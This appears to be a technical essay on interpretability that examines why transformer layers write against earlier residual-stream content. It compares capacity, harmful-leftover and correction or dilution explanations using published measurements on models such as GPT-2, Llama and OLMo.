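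One way to test it would be to let the erasure happen and then add the stale vector back into the stream that later components read. In a separate run, one would add some other feature of the same length that is irrelevant to the text. If erasure is only about space, the two should do about equal harm on average. If the stale vector does much more harm, the problem is what it represents and not the room it takes up. If neither does any harm, the model had space to spare. (A random vector would be a poor comparison, since Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found that models react less to random directions than to features.)

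### Trying to make a model forget a coin

If layers erase information to free capacity, a model should drop useless information when it is short of room and keep it when it has plenty. An informal experiment with toy transformers tested roughly this prediction. It extends the set-up of *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024), in which small transformers learn to predict sequences from hidden Markov models, random processes that move between hidden states and produce a token at each step. Shai and colleagues found that a linear map can recover the probabilities of the hidden states, given the tokens so far, from the residual stream.

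The new experiment added a "coin", a random element that affected the sequence during certain epochs and then stopped mattering. The result of the coin flip stayed readable in the stream long after it stopped being useful, although the researcher had expected the model to drop it. To check whether the model was still using the result, the researcher removed the direction that separated the average stream for one result from the average for the other. Predictions stayed just as accurate. Removing the same information while the coin still mattered made them much worse, so the method worked and the leftover information was useless.

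Training the model with a narrower stream did not make it drop the coin either, probably because the earlier tokens still reveal the result, so attention can recompute it at any point. But when the researcher trained models of various widths on many coins over six epochs, the narrower models did lose information about coins that no longer mattered, starting with the oldest.

This fits the capacity explanation fairly well. One useless feature does little harm, so erasing it has little benefit, and the losses began when many of them had to share a small stream. It is less clear why erasure should depend on a coin's age, since none of the old coins was useful any more.

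The experiment doesn't show erasure in the strict sense, though. A later token's stream contains information about an old coin only if attention brings it in. A narrow model could lose the coin if attention stopped bringing it in, even if no component wrote its negative to the stream. The researcher suggests repeating the experiment with a state-space model, which has to carry its memory forward from token to token and cannot look back at the earlier text. That would show more clearly what a model drops when it runs out of memory, but it still wouldn't show what layers do to a transformer's residual stream.

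### What the capacity explanation predicts

If layers erase features to save space, they should erase more when space is short. According to the noise formula, halving the width of the stream increases noise as much as doubling the number of active features. Among models with the same training data and number of layers, the narrower ones should erase more. Within one model, layers should erase more at token positions where many features are active.

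If erasure frees capacity, later components should also use it. They should write to the cleared directions more often than chance, or make more mistakes about other features when a researcher restores the erased vector.

The explanation also predicts that most erasure happens well before the last layers, because erasing a feature helps only the components that read the residual stream afterward, and few of these remain near the end. The massive activations in Llama 2 7B do not fit this prediction, because the model removes them when only two sublayers and the unembedding are left to benefit.

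Widening the stream should reduce erasure. Going from 512 to 1,024 dimensions lowers the noise from 50 active features from 0.31 to 0.22, the same reduction as erasing 25 of them. *Residual Matrix Transformers* (Mak and Flanigan, 2025) reports that a larger stream improves performance even when the rest of the model stays the same size, so the extra space does seem to help. But a model might fill a wider stream with new features and erase as much as before, so a fair test would also need to count the active features.

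## Second explanation: the information was useful only for a while

A language model often has to compute one result before it can compute another. Once it has the second, the first can cause errors, because later components respond to whatever is in the residual stream. If the first result is still there at the end, the unembedding includes it in the prediction. On this explanation, layers erase a feature because of what it represents, and would do so even if the stream had plenty of room.

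In this explanation, the harm comes from a systematic overlap between a leftover feature and a direction that a later layer reads. Suppose a late head responds to a direction that means "the answer is a colour". If an early step of some task involves a colour but the final answer is a country, the leftover feature activates that head on every such prompt and always pushes the prediction the same wrong way. Widening the stream shrinks the chance overlaps in the capacity explanation, which are zero on average, but it doesn't shrink this one, because training gave the head a large weight on exactly that direction.

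### How a leftover can change the top prediction

Take a prompt that asks for the opposite of a word, with a capital letter, so that "fast" should give "Slow". Suppose a middle layer writes a vector of length 5 for "slow", and later layers use it to write a vector for "Slow". The intermediate vector has a cosine of 0.8 with the unembedding direction for "slow" and 0.3 with the one for "Slow". If both directions have length 1, and ignoring normalisation, the logits are:

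| | "slow" | "Slow" |
|---|---|---|
| From the intermediate vector | 4.0 | 1.5 |
| From the later layers | 0 | 2.0 |
| Total if nothing is erased | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| Total if 90% of the intermediate vector is erased | 0.4 | 2.15 |

Without erasure, the model gives the wrong answer, "slow", but with erasure it answers "Slow" by a margin of 1.75 logits. For comparison, a vector of length 5 in a random direction of a 4,096-dimensional stream would typically shift a logit by only 0.08.

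A model could avoid the problem by keeping intermediate results in directions that the unembedding ignores, but models don't seem to do that in this task. *Internal Chain-of-Thought* (2025) applied the unembedding to the stream after every layer, a technique called the logit lens. The intermediate answer "slow" often ranked highest in the middle layers, and the final answer overtook it a few layers later.

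These rankings don't show whether any component erased "slow". In the example, the model would also get the right answer if the intermediate vector stayed unchanged and the later layers contributed 2.6 to "Slow" instead of 2.0.

### Why being useless is not enough

If a feature is no longer useful, later components have no reason to read it. That doesn't explain why a component would remove it. Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce its loss, which measures how bad its predictions are. Let r be the share of an old feature that remains in the stream, and L the loss. Training favours more erasure only where

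dL/dr > 0

which means that leaving more of the feature makes the predictions worse. For a feature that is useless but harmless, the derivative is zero, so nothing in the loss favours an eraser. Weight decay, a common training rule that steadily shrinks weights, would even tend to dismantle one.

In the "Slow" example, counting only the two tokens, L = log(1 + e^(2.5r − 2)), where r is the fraction of the intermediate vector that remains. The derivative with respect to r is 1.56 when the whole vector remains and 0.37 when a tenth of it remains. The pressure to erase therefore weakens as more of the vector is erased, which may be one reason researchers measure only partial erasure.

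The old coin results that stayed readable in the toy transformers' streams seem to have been harmless leftovers of this kind. *Do LLMs Really Think Step-by-step In Implicit Reasoning?* (2024) found something similar when a model had to solve multi-step problems without writing out the steps. Probes could still recover the result of the first step in the late layers. (This result was a value from the prompt, so attention could also have brought it back.)

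These cases fit the explanation if the leftovers did no harm. But researchers need to measure harm separately from erasure. If they call a feature harmful whenever a layer erases it and harmless whenever it survives, no observation could count against the explanation.

### Massive activations: used for most of the model, then cancelled

Massive activations are the best-understood case of a temporary write. They are extreme values that one or two early sublayers write at a few tokens. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) named them in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*. In Llama 2 7B, the researchers found at most four among the roughly 40,000 values in the stream for a short text. The largest was about 2,600, while the median across the stream was 0.2. The massive activations occurred at the first token and at the first full stop or line break.

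To test whether the model needs these massive values, the researchers set them to zero in the layer where they first appear. Average accuracy on five benchmarks fell from 68.95% to 36.75%. Zeroing the same number of median-sized values caused no drop. Fixing the massive values at their averages left accuracy at 68.94%, so they carry almost no information about the text, even though the model depends on them.

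When no token is relevant to an attention head, the head often attends to one of these tokens, because its attention weights must still add up to one. Many heads use the first token this way. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. In *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested the connection in Llama 3 8B by deleting the first MLP sublayer's output at the first token. Normally 85% to 100% of heads used that token as a sink, but after the deletion none did.

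Normalisation is a plausible reason why these values would be harmful later. Sun, Chen and colleagues report that the two largest values in Llama 2 7B average 2,557 and −1,507. At a token with those values, normalisation would divide every value in that token's 4,096-dimensional stream by about 46, so a typical value of 0.2 would become 0.004. If the stream reached the unembedding like this, the model would make nearly the same prediction whatever the preceding text was. That would be a serious problem after a full stop, because the next word depends on the earlier text.

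So the harm here would come from the vector's size, whereas in the "Slow" example it came from the vector's meaning. *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks* (Cancedda, 2024) provides some support for this. In Llama 2 13B, the fourth layer's MLP writes a huge vector at the first token. Almost all of it lies in the 5% of directions that the unembedding reads most weakly, so it should have little direct effect on the logits. The last few layers still erase it and replace it with a vector that encodes the model's predictions for the first word of a text.

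The timing also suggests that the removal serves the output. In the seven Llama and Qwen models that Sun, Canziani and colleagues examined in 2026, all the sublayers that do the removing are among the last seven. In Llama 3 8B, the last sublayer does it, so the unembedding is the only remaining component that the removal can affect.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues also found that, in Llama 2 7B, the MLP sublayers that add and remove the massive activations are the only ones with exceptionally strong weights for the affected coordinates. Training therefore seems to have developed weights specifically for the removal, as one would expect if the values would otherwise do harm. Normalisation removes the vector's true size from the input to the erasing sublayer, but the largest value varies by only about 5% between texts, so subtracting almost the same vector each time works fairly well.

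Not every model removes its massive activations, though. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that the first token's vector falls from more than 1,000 times the length of the other tokens' vectors to less than 10 times, mostly because the others grow. They suggest that more equal lengths give ordinary tokens more influence and make the unembedding numerically stable. But normalisation works on each token separately, so growth in the other vectors would not improve the prediction at the first token. In the standard transformer that *Multi-Gate Residuals* (2026) used for comparison, the largest values kept rising up to the output. That measurement pooled all tokens, so the late peaks may be at different tokens from the early ones.

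It is also doubtful that models need such large values in the first place. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens each, with different kinds of normalisation. When they also normalised each sublayer's output, the largest value fell from 3,818 to 520. Heads used attention sinks almost as much as before, and the model's predictions were slightly better. This suggests that the huge write, and with it the need to remove it, is largely a by-product of the standard design. (In a test by Vemula (2026), in *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust*, however, they came back even in a model with a separate erasable scratchpad.)

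Zeroing the values early shows that the model uses them. To show that they later become harmful, one would have to block their removal in the last layers and see whether predictions get worse at the affected tokens.

### Losing the identity of the current token

The stream at each position starts as the embedding of the current token and has to end as a prediction of the next one. Earlier layers need the current token's identity, but in later layers it may distort the prediction. This is easiest to see in models such as GPT-2, which use the same matrix for the embedding and the unembedding. In these models, any remnant of the embedding for "school" directly raises the logit for "school", although the word rarely follows itself.

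*Neurons in Large Language Models* (2023) describes neurons that seem to deal with this problem. Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis ran Meta's open OPT models, which have 125 million to 66 billion parameters, on more than 5 million tokens of text. In the first half of each model, they looked for token detectors, which are neurons that activate almost only on one to five particular tokens, and at least 95% of the times those tokens appear. The largest model has 5,351 token detectors, which together respond to more than 10,000 different tokens.

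The researchers then compared each detector's output with the unembedding directions. For over 80% of the detectors, the output pointed away from the tokens that activate the detector. For example, one neuron activates on forms of "school", raises the logits of "girl", "boy" and "district", and lowers the logit of "school" itself. Voita and colleagues concluded that models explicitly remove the current token's identity rather than merely obscuring it with later writes.

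This nearly fits the definition of erasure, since the neurons detect a token and write against it. But the comparison does not show how much of the token's identity leaves the stream. Lowering the logit of "school" after "school" would be useful even if no trace of the embedding remained, because the word rarely repeats. Measuring the projection ratio of the original embedding before and after these neurons act would help show whether they remove the embedding or only make a repeat less likely.

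Feucht and colleagues found with probes that Llama models seem to lose the identity of tokens inside longer words much earlier. Harm to the final prediction is a less natural explanation for this early loss, because most of the model's layers come after it. But intermediate layers could respond wrongly to the parts of a word. For example, "astern" is a nautical term, and a component that responded to it could add something about ships to a sentence about Northeastern University. The same could happen with "Wars" in "Star Wars".

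If this explanation is right, the loss of token information should line up with groups of tokens that have a meaning as a unit. Feucht and colleagues scored groups of tokens based on how far the probes' confidence in the correct tokens fell between layers 1 and 9. They used the scores to divide 500 Wikipedia articles into segments and collected the groups of tokens that came up more than once. For Llama-2-7b, 44.9% of these were multi-token words or names, but for Llama-3-8b only 5% were. The Llama-3-8b figure may understate the match, because that model has a larger vocabulary and its segments included meaningful phrases such as "gold medalists". The method also missed most words and names in both models, so the results at best suggest a link between the loss and whole-word meanings.

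### "Residual sharpening" in the last layers

Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, propose that models remove harmful leftover information in a separate stage of processing. They deleted single layers and swapped neighbouring ones in GPT-2 and Pythia models. The models tolerated this well in the middle layers, but deleting the first or last layer did great damage. Based on these and other measurements, they divide a model's layers into four overlapping stages. In the last stage, called residual sharpening, the final layers improve the prediction by "eliminating obsolete features that add noise to the prediction".

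Their main evidence is a count of suppression neurons, which are MLP neurons whose output strongly lowers the logits of a particular set of tokens. Prediction neurons, which do the opposite, appear around the middle of the model and are most common about 85% of the way through. In the last few layers, suppression neurons outnumber prediction neurons. The MLP sublayers also write their largest outputs near the end.

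We would expect this if the last layers removed features that distort the output, but Lad and colleagues suggest that the neurons may instead suppress tokens that can't come next or reduce overconfidence. In some Pythia models, predictions become less certain in the final layers, which fits a reduction in overconfidence. The count also relies only on output weights, so it can't show that a neuron reads something an earlier component wrote. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) compares input weights with output weights and suggests that depletion neurons, which write against a direction they detect, carry out residual sharpening.

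One of Lad and colleagues' own experiments makes the obsolete-features interpretation less convincing. They trained probes on individual neurons' activity to predict whether the next token would be "ing", and the most accurate probes used suppression neurons. This suggests that such neurons respond to likely next tokens, whereas a neuron that clears away obsolete features should respond to those features.

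### What this explanation predicts

If layers erase features that have become harmful, they should erase each one only after the last sublayer that uses it. One could find that sublayer by hiding the feature from each sublayer in turn and noting the last one where hiding it makes predictions worse. The erasure need not come immediately afterward, because a feature that would harm only the final prediction can stay until the last layer.

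Unfamiliar names would be a good test of this explanation. A model has no stored meaning for the name of an invented town, so it may need information about the separate tokens for longer and should erase it later or not at all. Feucht and colleagues tested only known names.

This explanation also predicts that erasers remove features that would cause errors in later components or the unembedding. They should remove even a rare feature if it would change the answer whenever it appears, but could leave a common feature that overlaps with nothing important. The capacity explanation instead predicts that erasers mostly remove large and common features.

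Finally, the amount of erasure should not depend directly on the width of the stream. Voita and colleagues found more token detectors in larger OPT models, which have wider streams. This is slight evidence against the idea that erasure is mainly a response to lack of space, although the larger models also have more neurons of every kind. Width could still affect erasure indirectly, because a wider stream may have more directions that the unembedding barely reads, where intermediate results could stay without doing harm. A fair test would therefore compare how often narrow and wide models erase features that overlap equally with the unembedding directions of wrong answers.

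## Third explanation: much apparent erasure is correction, suppression or dilution

A component may write a vector that opposes an earlier one in order to replace an old estimate with a better one, or to lower the score of a token that earlier layers scored too highly. Old content can also lose influence without being removed, because later layers write larger vectors. Both explanations so far leave out these cases, because they assume that a layer removes a feature when the model no longer uses it.

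Correction and suppression can still meet the definition of erasure, since the component reads an earlier write and adds its negative. For these two, the disagreement is about why the component does this. Dilution doesn't meet the definition.

### Replacing an estimate means subtracting the old one

Suppose a model processes the sentence "The river had burst its bank". An early layer uses only the word "bank" and writes a vector a for the financial meaning. A later layer uses "river" to identify the correct vector, b, for the riverbank meaning. The later layer can only add to the stream, so if it adds b, the stream contains both meanings. To replace a with b, it has to add b − a.

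When a layer replaces an estimate a with a new estimate b by adding b − a, the −a term looks exactly like clean-up. If a and b have the same length and are perpendicular, the projection ratio of the layer's output along a is −1, the same as if the layer had only erased a. If they have the same length but a cosine similarity of 0.8, the ratio is only −0.2. A partial removal may therefore be a small revision rather than a failed attempt at full removal.

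Some researchers think that much of a transformer works this way. Rushing and Nanda discuss the iterative inference hypothesis, on which each layer treats the stream as a guess at the final answer and reduces the error. In the simplest version, each layer moves the stream h a fraction η of the way towards a target y:

h_next = h + η(y − h) = (1 − η)h + ηy

Each layer then removes a fraction η of its input and adds back the parts that belong in the target. With η = 0.1, about half of the original guess is gone after seven layers, although no layer removed any of it for being out of date.

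Rushing and Nanda found some evidence for the hypothesis by adding a head's output to its own input from the residual stream. Some heads then contributed less to the correct token's logit, as one would expect if a head adds less when the stream already contains what it would add. Other heads contributed more, which fits the hypothesis less well.

They also noticed that when heads with basic functions, such as copying information from the previous token, were disabled, other heads did not seem to compensate. If every layer were improving a shared guess, later heads should compensate here too. But this observation was informal. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) later tested four kinds of head, including induction heads, which continue repeated sequences. In 11 of 12 tests, the heads whose influence grew after others were disabled tended to be the ones that repaired the behaviour.

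*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) also interprets opposition between neighbouring layers as correction. *Closed Gates Leak* (2026) reports that this opposition emerges during training, and that the larger a layer's write is, the larger the next layer's opposing write.

*Closed Gates Leak* also points to a more mundane cause. In many current models, each MLP neuron takes two readings of the stream, passes one through a gate function called Swish, and multiplies the result by the other. When the gate is closed, meaning its input is negative, Swish returns a small negative number instead of zero (an input of −1 gives −0.27). A neuron that strengthens the direction it reads when its gate is open therefore weakens that direction slightly when the gate is closed. Across thousands of neurons, this could shrink old content in proportion to its size, even if no component had detected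 an error or outdated information.

### Copy suppression

The best-understood component that writes against earlier layers is L10H7, an attention head in the second-last layer of GPT-2 Small. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) explains what it does with the text "All's fair in love and". Earlier layers predict "love", because a word that has already appeared is more likely to appear again. L10H7 detects this prediction, attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which makes the correct word, "war", more likely.

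To measure how much of the head's behaviour this accounts for, the researchers kept only its negative effect on the tokens it attends to, and only for the 5% of tokens in the context that the model was predicting most strongly. The stripped-down head reproduced 76.9% of the original's effect on the model's output probabilities.

L10H7 doesn't seem to be freeing space. Most of its effect on the loss came from its direct contribution to the logits, and very little of the model remains after it to benefit from a clearer stream. It may not remove the vector that earlier heads wrote. The current prediction determines where the head attends, but the vector it subtracts is computed from the earlier "love". This lowers the logit of "love" but can leave in place anything else that the earlier heads wrote at the current position.

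A more likely benefit is better calibration. Most heads in GPT-2 Small make the model more overconfident, but L10H7 stands out for making it less so. Overconfidence raises the average loss because the loss on a token is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. Suppose a model raises the probability of its top token from 99% to 99.9%, and only one other token is possible. The loss falls by 0.009 if the top token is correct but rises by 2.3 if the other token is. The change therefore lowers the average loss only if the top token is correct more than 99.6% of the time.

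McDougall and colleagues don't claim that this is why such heads form. They also suggest that the heads may counteract naive copying by early layers, or the tendency to predict the current token again in models that use one matrix for both the embedding and the unembedding. The shared matrix can't be the whole reason, because they also found copy suppression, though weaker, in Pythia models, which have separate matrices.

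### What happens when the earlier write disappears

Later components also push against the top prediction in larger models. In *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023), Google DeepMind researchers ran 1,209 factual prompts through a 7-billion-parameter model from the company's Chinchilla family. They replaced the output of one attention sublayer with its output on other prompts, and measured how every later sublayer's contribution to the top token changed.

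In many cases a later attention sublayer contributed more, which the researchers named the Hydra effect. Late MLP sublayers that normally lowered the top token's logit also lowered it less. In the middle layers, these responses together made up for about 70% of the lost logit.

McGrath and colleagues suggested that the MLP sublayers perform "erasure/memory management". But they measured only the effect on the top token's logit, and MLP sublayers that kept predictions from becoming too confident would produce the same result. They list a possible "recalibration" effect among their open questions.

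Erasure and backup look alike when an earlier component is disabled, but they differ in the intact model. An eraser already suppresses the token, and suppresses it less when the write it reads is gone, an effect called anti-erasure. A backup component contributes little until the original is disabled. Both contribute to self-repair in GPT-2 Small. When McDougall and colleagues disabled three heads that copy a name to the output, L10H7 and another suppressing head suppressed the name less, which accounted for 39% of the compensation by later heads. Much of the rest came from backup heads that began to copy the name.

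Some self-repair comes from the final normalisation rather than from a later component. Disabling a head usually reduces the norm of the final residual stream, so normalisation scales up everything else. For example, suppose the correct token has a logit of 15, of which the head supplies 0.5, and disabling the head scales up the rest by 2%. The logit becomes 14.5 × 1.02 = 14.79, so it falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat the figure as a rough guide. A small drop in the logit after disabling a head is therefore not good evidence that another component had been erasing the head's output.

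### Does suppression respond to overconfidence?

Deleting a write shows only whether later components respond to its absence. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, varied the strength of the signal instead. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether factual statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for just over half of the total effect on the verdict. The researchers turned these neurons' signal down in steps, through zero, to the value it would have for the opposite answer. A later component's contribution to the correct verdict roughly followed a straight line:

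E = own + γλ

Here λ is the strength of the signal, which is 1 in a normal run and −1 when reversed. The constant "own" is what the component contributes when λ is zero, and γ is negative if the component opposes the signal. Of the 81 later components tested, 68 had a γ reliably different from zero, and in 52 of these it was negative. Rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the responses checked. (The researchers had picked components whose output promotes or suppresses words to do with truth, so the count doesn't show how common such opposition is.)

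On this account, the opposing components already push against the signal in normal operation, and they push less when it is deleted, so no component has to detect the damage. But the straight line doesn't show what the opposition is for, because an eraser that removed a fixed share of every write would also produce one. Suppression aimed at overconfidence should perhaps increase faster as the signal gets stronger, but the experiment never raised the signal above its normal strength.

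In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) looked for overconfidence more directly. They gave six Pythia models sentences in which, for example, Mary and John visit a shop and John then hands someone a drink, so the next word should be "Mary". After each layer, they used the logit lens to measure how far "Mary" was ahead of "John". The lead peaked before the output and then fell in the four smaller models, but was highest at the output in the two largest.

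Copy-suppression heads also had a much stronger effect in the smallest model, where they took 1.1 logits off the lead (about 25% of the final value), compared with 0.2 logits (about 5%) in the 12-billion-parameter model. During training, suppression broadly followed the size of the overshoot.

These results fit the idea that suppression corrects an excess, but part of the link may be arithmetic. If a late head subtracts 1.1 logits and nothing after it adds them back, the lead before that head must be higher than the final lead. The overshoot could equally be a result of the suppression or its cause. Gupta and colleagues point out that they only observed training, without intervening in it. Larger models have wider streams, so the capacity explanation also predicts less negative writing in them.

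### Outgrowing old content instead of deleting it

In 2023, two interpretability researchers measured the norm, or length, of the residual stream in GPT2-XL, which has 48 layers. It grew by about 4.5% per layer between layers 5 and 41. Their best guess was that this happens because normalisation makes old content hard to delete but easy to overshadow with new content.

Deletion is hard because the eraser reads the stream after normalisation, so the amount it removes depends on the length of the whole stream. Suppose the stream has length 10 and contains a written vector of length 2. If normalisation scales the stream to length 1, the eraser receives the vector at length 0.2. If its weights multiply this by −10, it writes −2 and removes the vector exactly. On another text, the stream has length 20 and contains the same vector. The eraser receives it at length 0.1, writes −1 and leaves half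 of it behind. If the stream had length 5, the eraser would write −4 and leave a vector of length 2 pointing the opposite way.

*Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) describes the general problem that normalisation removes information about the stream's norm, which a layer needs to calibrate its output.

Overshadowing old content needs no such precision. If the norm of the stream doubles, every old vector counts for half as much in what the next sublayer reads. But this is slow at 4.5% per layer, since the number of layers needed for the norm to double is

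ln 2 / ln 1.045 ≈ 16

Dilution is far too slow to explain erasure by the next layer. It reduces a write's relative weight by only about 4% per layer, so reducing it to 12% would take 48 layers, the whole depth of GPT2-XL. In GELU-4L, six heads reduced L0H2's output to 12% in a single sublayer.

Dilution also weakens old content that later layers still need, so the two researchers suggested that a few components might amplify information that has to last. One of them added that dilution might make communication in the network more local, with each layer mostly reading what recent layers had written. This idea later inspired an experiment on how many layers use a given write.

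### Is the growth there to dilute anything?

The growth of the residual stream norm in GPT2-XL seems to come from the weights. The attention weights that write to the stream get larger with depth at about the same rate as the attention outputs. Given random inputs of a fixed size, the MLP sublayers also produced outputs that grew with depth from layer 30 to layer 43. If layers only added unrelated vectors of equal length, the norm would grow with the square root of the number of layers, which is much slower than exponential growth in a deep network.

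But the outputs in GPT2-XL are too small to produce the observed growth unless they partly point in the same direction as the existing stream. That complicates the guess about overshadowing, because a write in the same direction strengthens some of the old content.

*SiameseNorm* (2026) treats the stream's growth as a problem for the model, because later layers have to learn to write ever larger vectors to have much effect. On this view, dilution is a side effect of the standard design, not a way for the model to discard information. *LayerRoPE* (2026) lists several newer designs meant to limit the growth.

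The 2023 measurements also show the norm falling in some models from EleutherAI, a non-profit research group. Adding a vector can shorten the stream only if the vector points partly against it, so layers in these models must be cancelling some of what is there. The researchers suggested that a model may be able to delete content if it can predict the norm well enough.

The norm also falls at the first token, where the stream is easy to predict. The first token can't attend to any other, so if every text begins with the same marker, the stream there is the same in every text. Training can then find fixed weights that subtract exactly the right amount. Massive activations, which often occur at this token, are easy to cancel for the same reason.

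Regular tokens may undergo much less dilution than an average over all tokens suggests. *Rethinking Normalization Placement for LLMs* (2026) reports measurements from a model that gained layers in stages during training. As depth grew, the typical size of the stream's values rose from 119 to 425 at document boundaries, but only from 7.1 to 11.5 at regular tokens. An old write at a regular token would therefore keep about 62% of its relative weight.

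### How to tell these from clean-up

If negative writes are corrections, they should appear when the model changes its estimate. Suppose early layers write the financial meaning of "bank" by default. Later layers should remove it in "The river had burst its bank" but keep it in "The robber ran out of the bank", where it is correct. If layers instead remove features that are no longer needed, they should eventually remove the financial meaning in both sentences.

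If negative writes hold back overconfident predictions, they should grow with the model's confidence, act mostly through the logits, and have little effect on features that don't help predict the next token. L0H2's output in GELU-4L is hard to interpret as an estimate that later layers revise, because it barely depends on the text. Its removal could still be a kind of suppression that counters the constant boost to "bottom" and "State".

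Dilution and step-by-step refinement should both produce gradual change. Dilution doesn't change the projection ratio as the stream grows, while refinement should lower it a little at each layer. A sudden drop at one sublayer, like the one in GELU-4L, is evidence against both, although a layer that replaced its whole estimate at once could also cause such a drop.

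## Where in the network layers remove information

Most erasure should happen early enough for many later layers to use the freed capacity if its purpose is to free capacity, but much of it should happen near the end if its purpose is to protect the final prediction. Two sets of whole-model measurements published in 2025 could help decide between these explanations, but they seem to conflict. Csordás and colleagues found that layers mostly write against the residual stream in the first half of a model and strengthen it in the second half. Gerstner and Schütze found that many MLP neurons in the early-middle layers strengthen what they detect, while neurons in later layers tend to weaken it.

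### Comparing each layer's output with the stream

Csordás and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers, on ten random examples from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. They chose maths because earlier studies had found that deleting or swapping layers damages it most. In each layer they recorded the stream h that the layer received, the attention output a and the MLP output m, and averaged three cosines:

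- whole layer: cos(a + m, h)
- attention: cos(a, h)
- MLP: cos(m, h + a)

The MLP's output is compared with h + a because the attention output is already in the stream when the MLP reads it.

The cosine was close to zero in the first layer, which the researchers interpret as the layer gathering context from nearby tokens. It was then mostly positive, turned mostly negative for the rest of the first half of the network, and switched sharply to positive around the middle. At about the same depth, the layers' outputs also became much smaller relative to the stream and stayed small until the last few layers. The other Llama and Qwen models they tested showed a similar pattern of cosines.

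Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, repeated the measurement on 12 models from the Qwen-2.5 family, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They used GSM8K, harder competition maths, and HellaSwag, a test of everyday language understanding. The average cosine turned positive between 56% and 75% of the way through the model in 35 of the 36 combinations of model and test, and at 43% in the other. So the negative phase isn't limited to one model or to maths.

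### Comparing what a neuron reads with what it writes

Gerstner and Schütze looked at the weights of 12 models whose MLP neurons have gates. The output of one such neuron is

Swish(w_gate · x) × (w_in · x) × w_out

where x is the normalised stream, w_gate and w_in are the two directions the neuron reads, and w_out is the direction it writes. Swish is the gate function, which passes large positive values almost unchanged but leaks slightly when the gate is closed.

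The researchers sorted neurons by the cosines between these directions, with a threshold of 0.5. An enrichment neuron writes roughly the direction it reads, and a depletion neuron writes roughly the opposite. In the "conditional" versions, the gate reads a different direction, so something else in the stream determines whether the neuron acts. The table gives the definitions, with each class's share of the 352,256 neurons in OLMo-7B, an open model. (The shares include some unusual variants that the researchers counted separately.)

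| Class | cos(w_in, w_out) | Size of cos(w_gate, w_out) | Share in OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | above 0.5 | above 0.5 | 0.07% |
| Conditional enrichment | above 0.5 | below 0.5 | 34.7% |
| Depletion | below −0.5 | above 0.5 | 0.24% |
| Conditional depletion | below −0.5 | below 0.5 | 3.5% |
| Proportional change | between −0.5 and 0.5 | above 0.5 | 6.8% |
| Orthogonal output | between −0.5 and 0.5 | below 0.5 | 54.6% |

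In Llama-3.2-3B, which has 28 layers, about 25% of neurons are outside the orthogonal output class. The share rises to as much as 50% in layers 7 to 11. Across the whole model, more than 80% of the neurons outside this class are conditional enrichment neurons. The late layers have relatively few neurons outside the class, and these are often proportional change or depletion neurons.

In all 12 models, the median cosine between w_in and w_out peaks in the early-middle layers and later falls below zero. Layers 7 to 11 of a 28-layer model are about 25% to 40% of the way through, so the peak probably falls within the phase where layers mostly write against the stream.

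Late layers tend only weakly towards depletion. A negative median means that over half the neurons in a layer have a cosine below zero, but most of those cosines are far from −0.5. Some models also have many conditional depletion neurons before the last layers. In OLMo-1B, their share peaks at 17% of neurons in layer 9 of 16.

### A depletion neuron doesn't always deplete

A depletion neuron that Gerstner and Schütze studied in the last layer of OLMo-7B shows why weights alone are not a reliable guide to erasure. The neuron writes against the direction for "again". It often activates strongly at punctuation where the next word is "meanwhile" or "instead", so it may prevent the model from predicting the similar word "again". But at the token "once", where "again" is a plausible next word, the gate is slightly negative, so the neuron's output changes sign and reinforces "again".

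The other is a conditional depletion neuron. It promotes "these", as in "these days", when "these" is absent from the stream and words such as "today" and "nowadays" are present. Its input and output directions are opposed because it responds to the absence of the feature it writes. Nothing in this example suggests that it removes what an earlier component wrote.

Even a neuron whose input and output directions are clearly opposed mostly writes something new. If the cosine between the two directions is −0.6, only 36% of the squared length of what it writes lies along the direction it reads, and the other 64% is perpendicular. Enrichment neurons also mostly write something new, which is why the researchers describe them as adding related information, for example "Dublin" when the stream contains "Ireland".

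### Differences in models, text and attention

The choice of models can't easily explain the disagreement, because both studies included Llama and Qwen models with gated neurons. Model choice does matter when comparing these studies with older work. Gerstner and Schütze point out that Gurnee and colleagues found depletion neurons mostly in earlier layers in GPT-2, whose neurons have no separate gate.

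The input text could affect the size of the cosines. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* counted how often neighbouring layers of Llama 3.1 8B write opposing vectors, with a cosine below −0.1. On average, 12.4 of the 31 neighbouring pairs did so at a line break, compared with 7.6 at the word "sustainability". Numbers and punctuation also had high counts, so maths problems may make a model look more prone to erasure than ordinary prose would. But the same study also found opposition between neighbouring layers in Wikipedia articles, mostly in the first two-thirds of each model, and the Qwen results on HellaSwag show that the sign change isn't limited to maths.

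Gerstner and Schütze examined only MLP neurons, whereas a layer's output also includes attention, but this difference doesn't resolve the disagreement either. Attention heads don't seem to be responsible for the early erasing. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* found that the outputs of different attention sublayers tend to point the same way, while MLP outputs tend to oppose both the preceding MLP's output and the preceding attention output. The paper compared sublayers with each other rather than with the whole stream, but its results suggest that MLPs do much of the opposing in the layers where conditional enrichment neurons are most common.

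### How enriching neurons could add up to an erasing layer

The main difference between the two measurements is probably that one uses weights and the other uses activity on real text. The sign of the MLP's cosine depends on the dot product of its output with the stream it is added to, h′ = h + a. This is a sum over neurons:

m · h′ = Σᵢ Swish(w_gate,ᵢ · x) × (w_in,ᵢ · x) × (w_out,ᵢ · h′)

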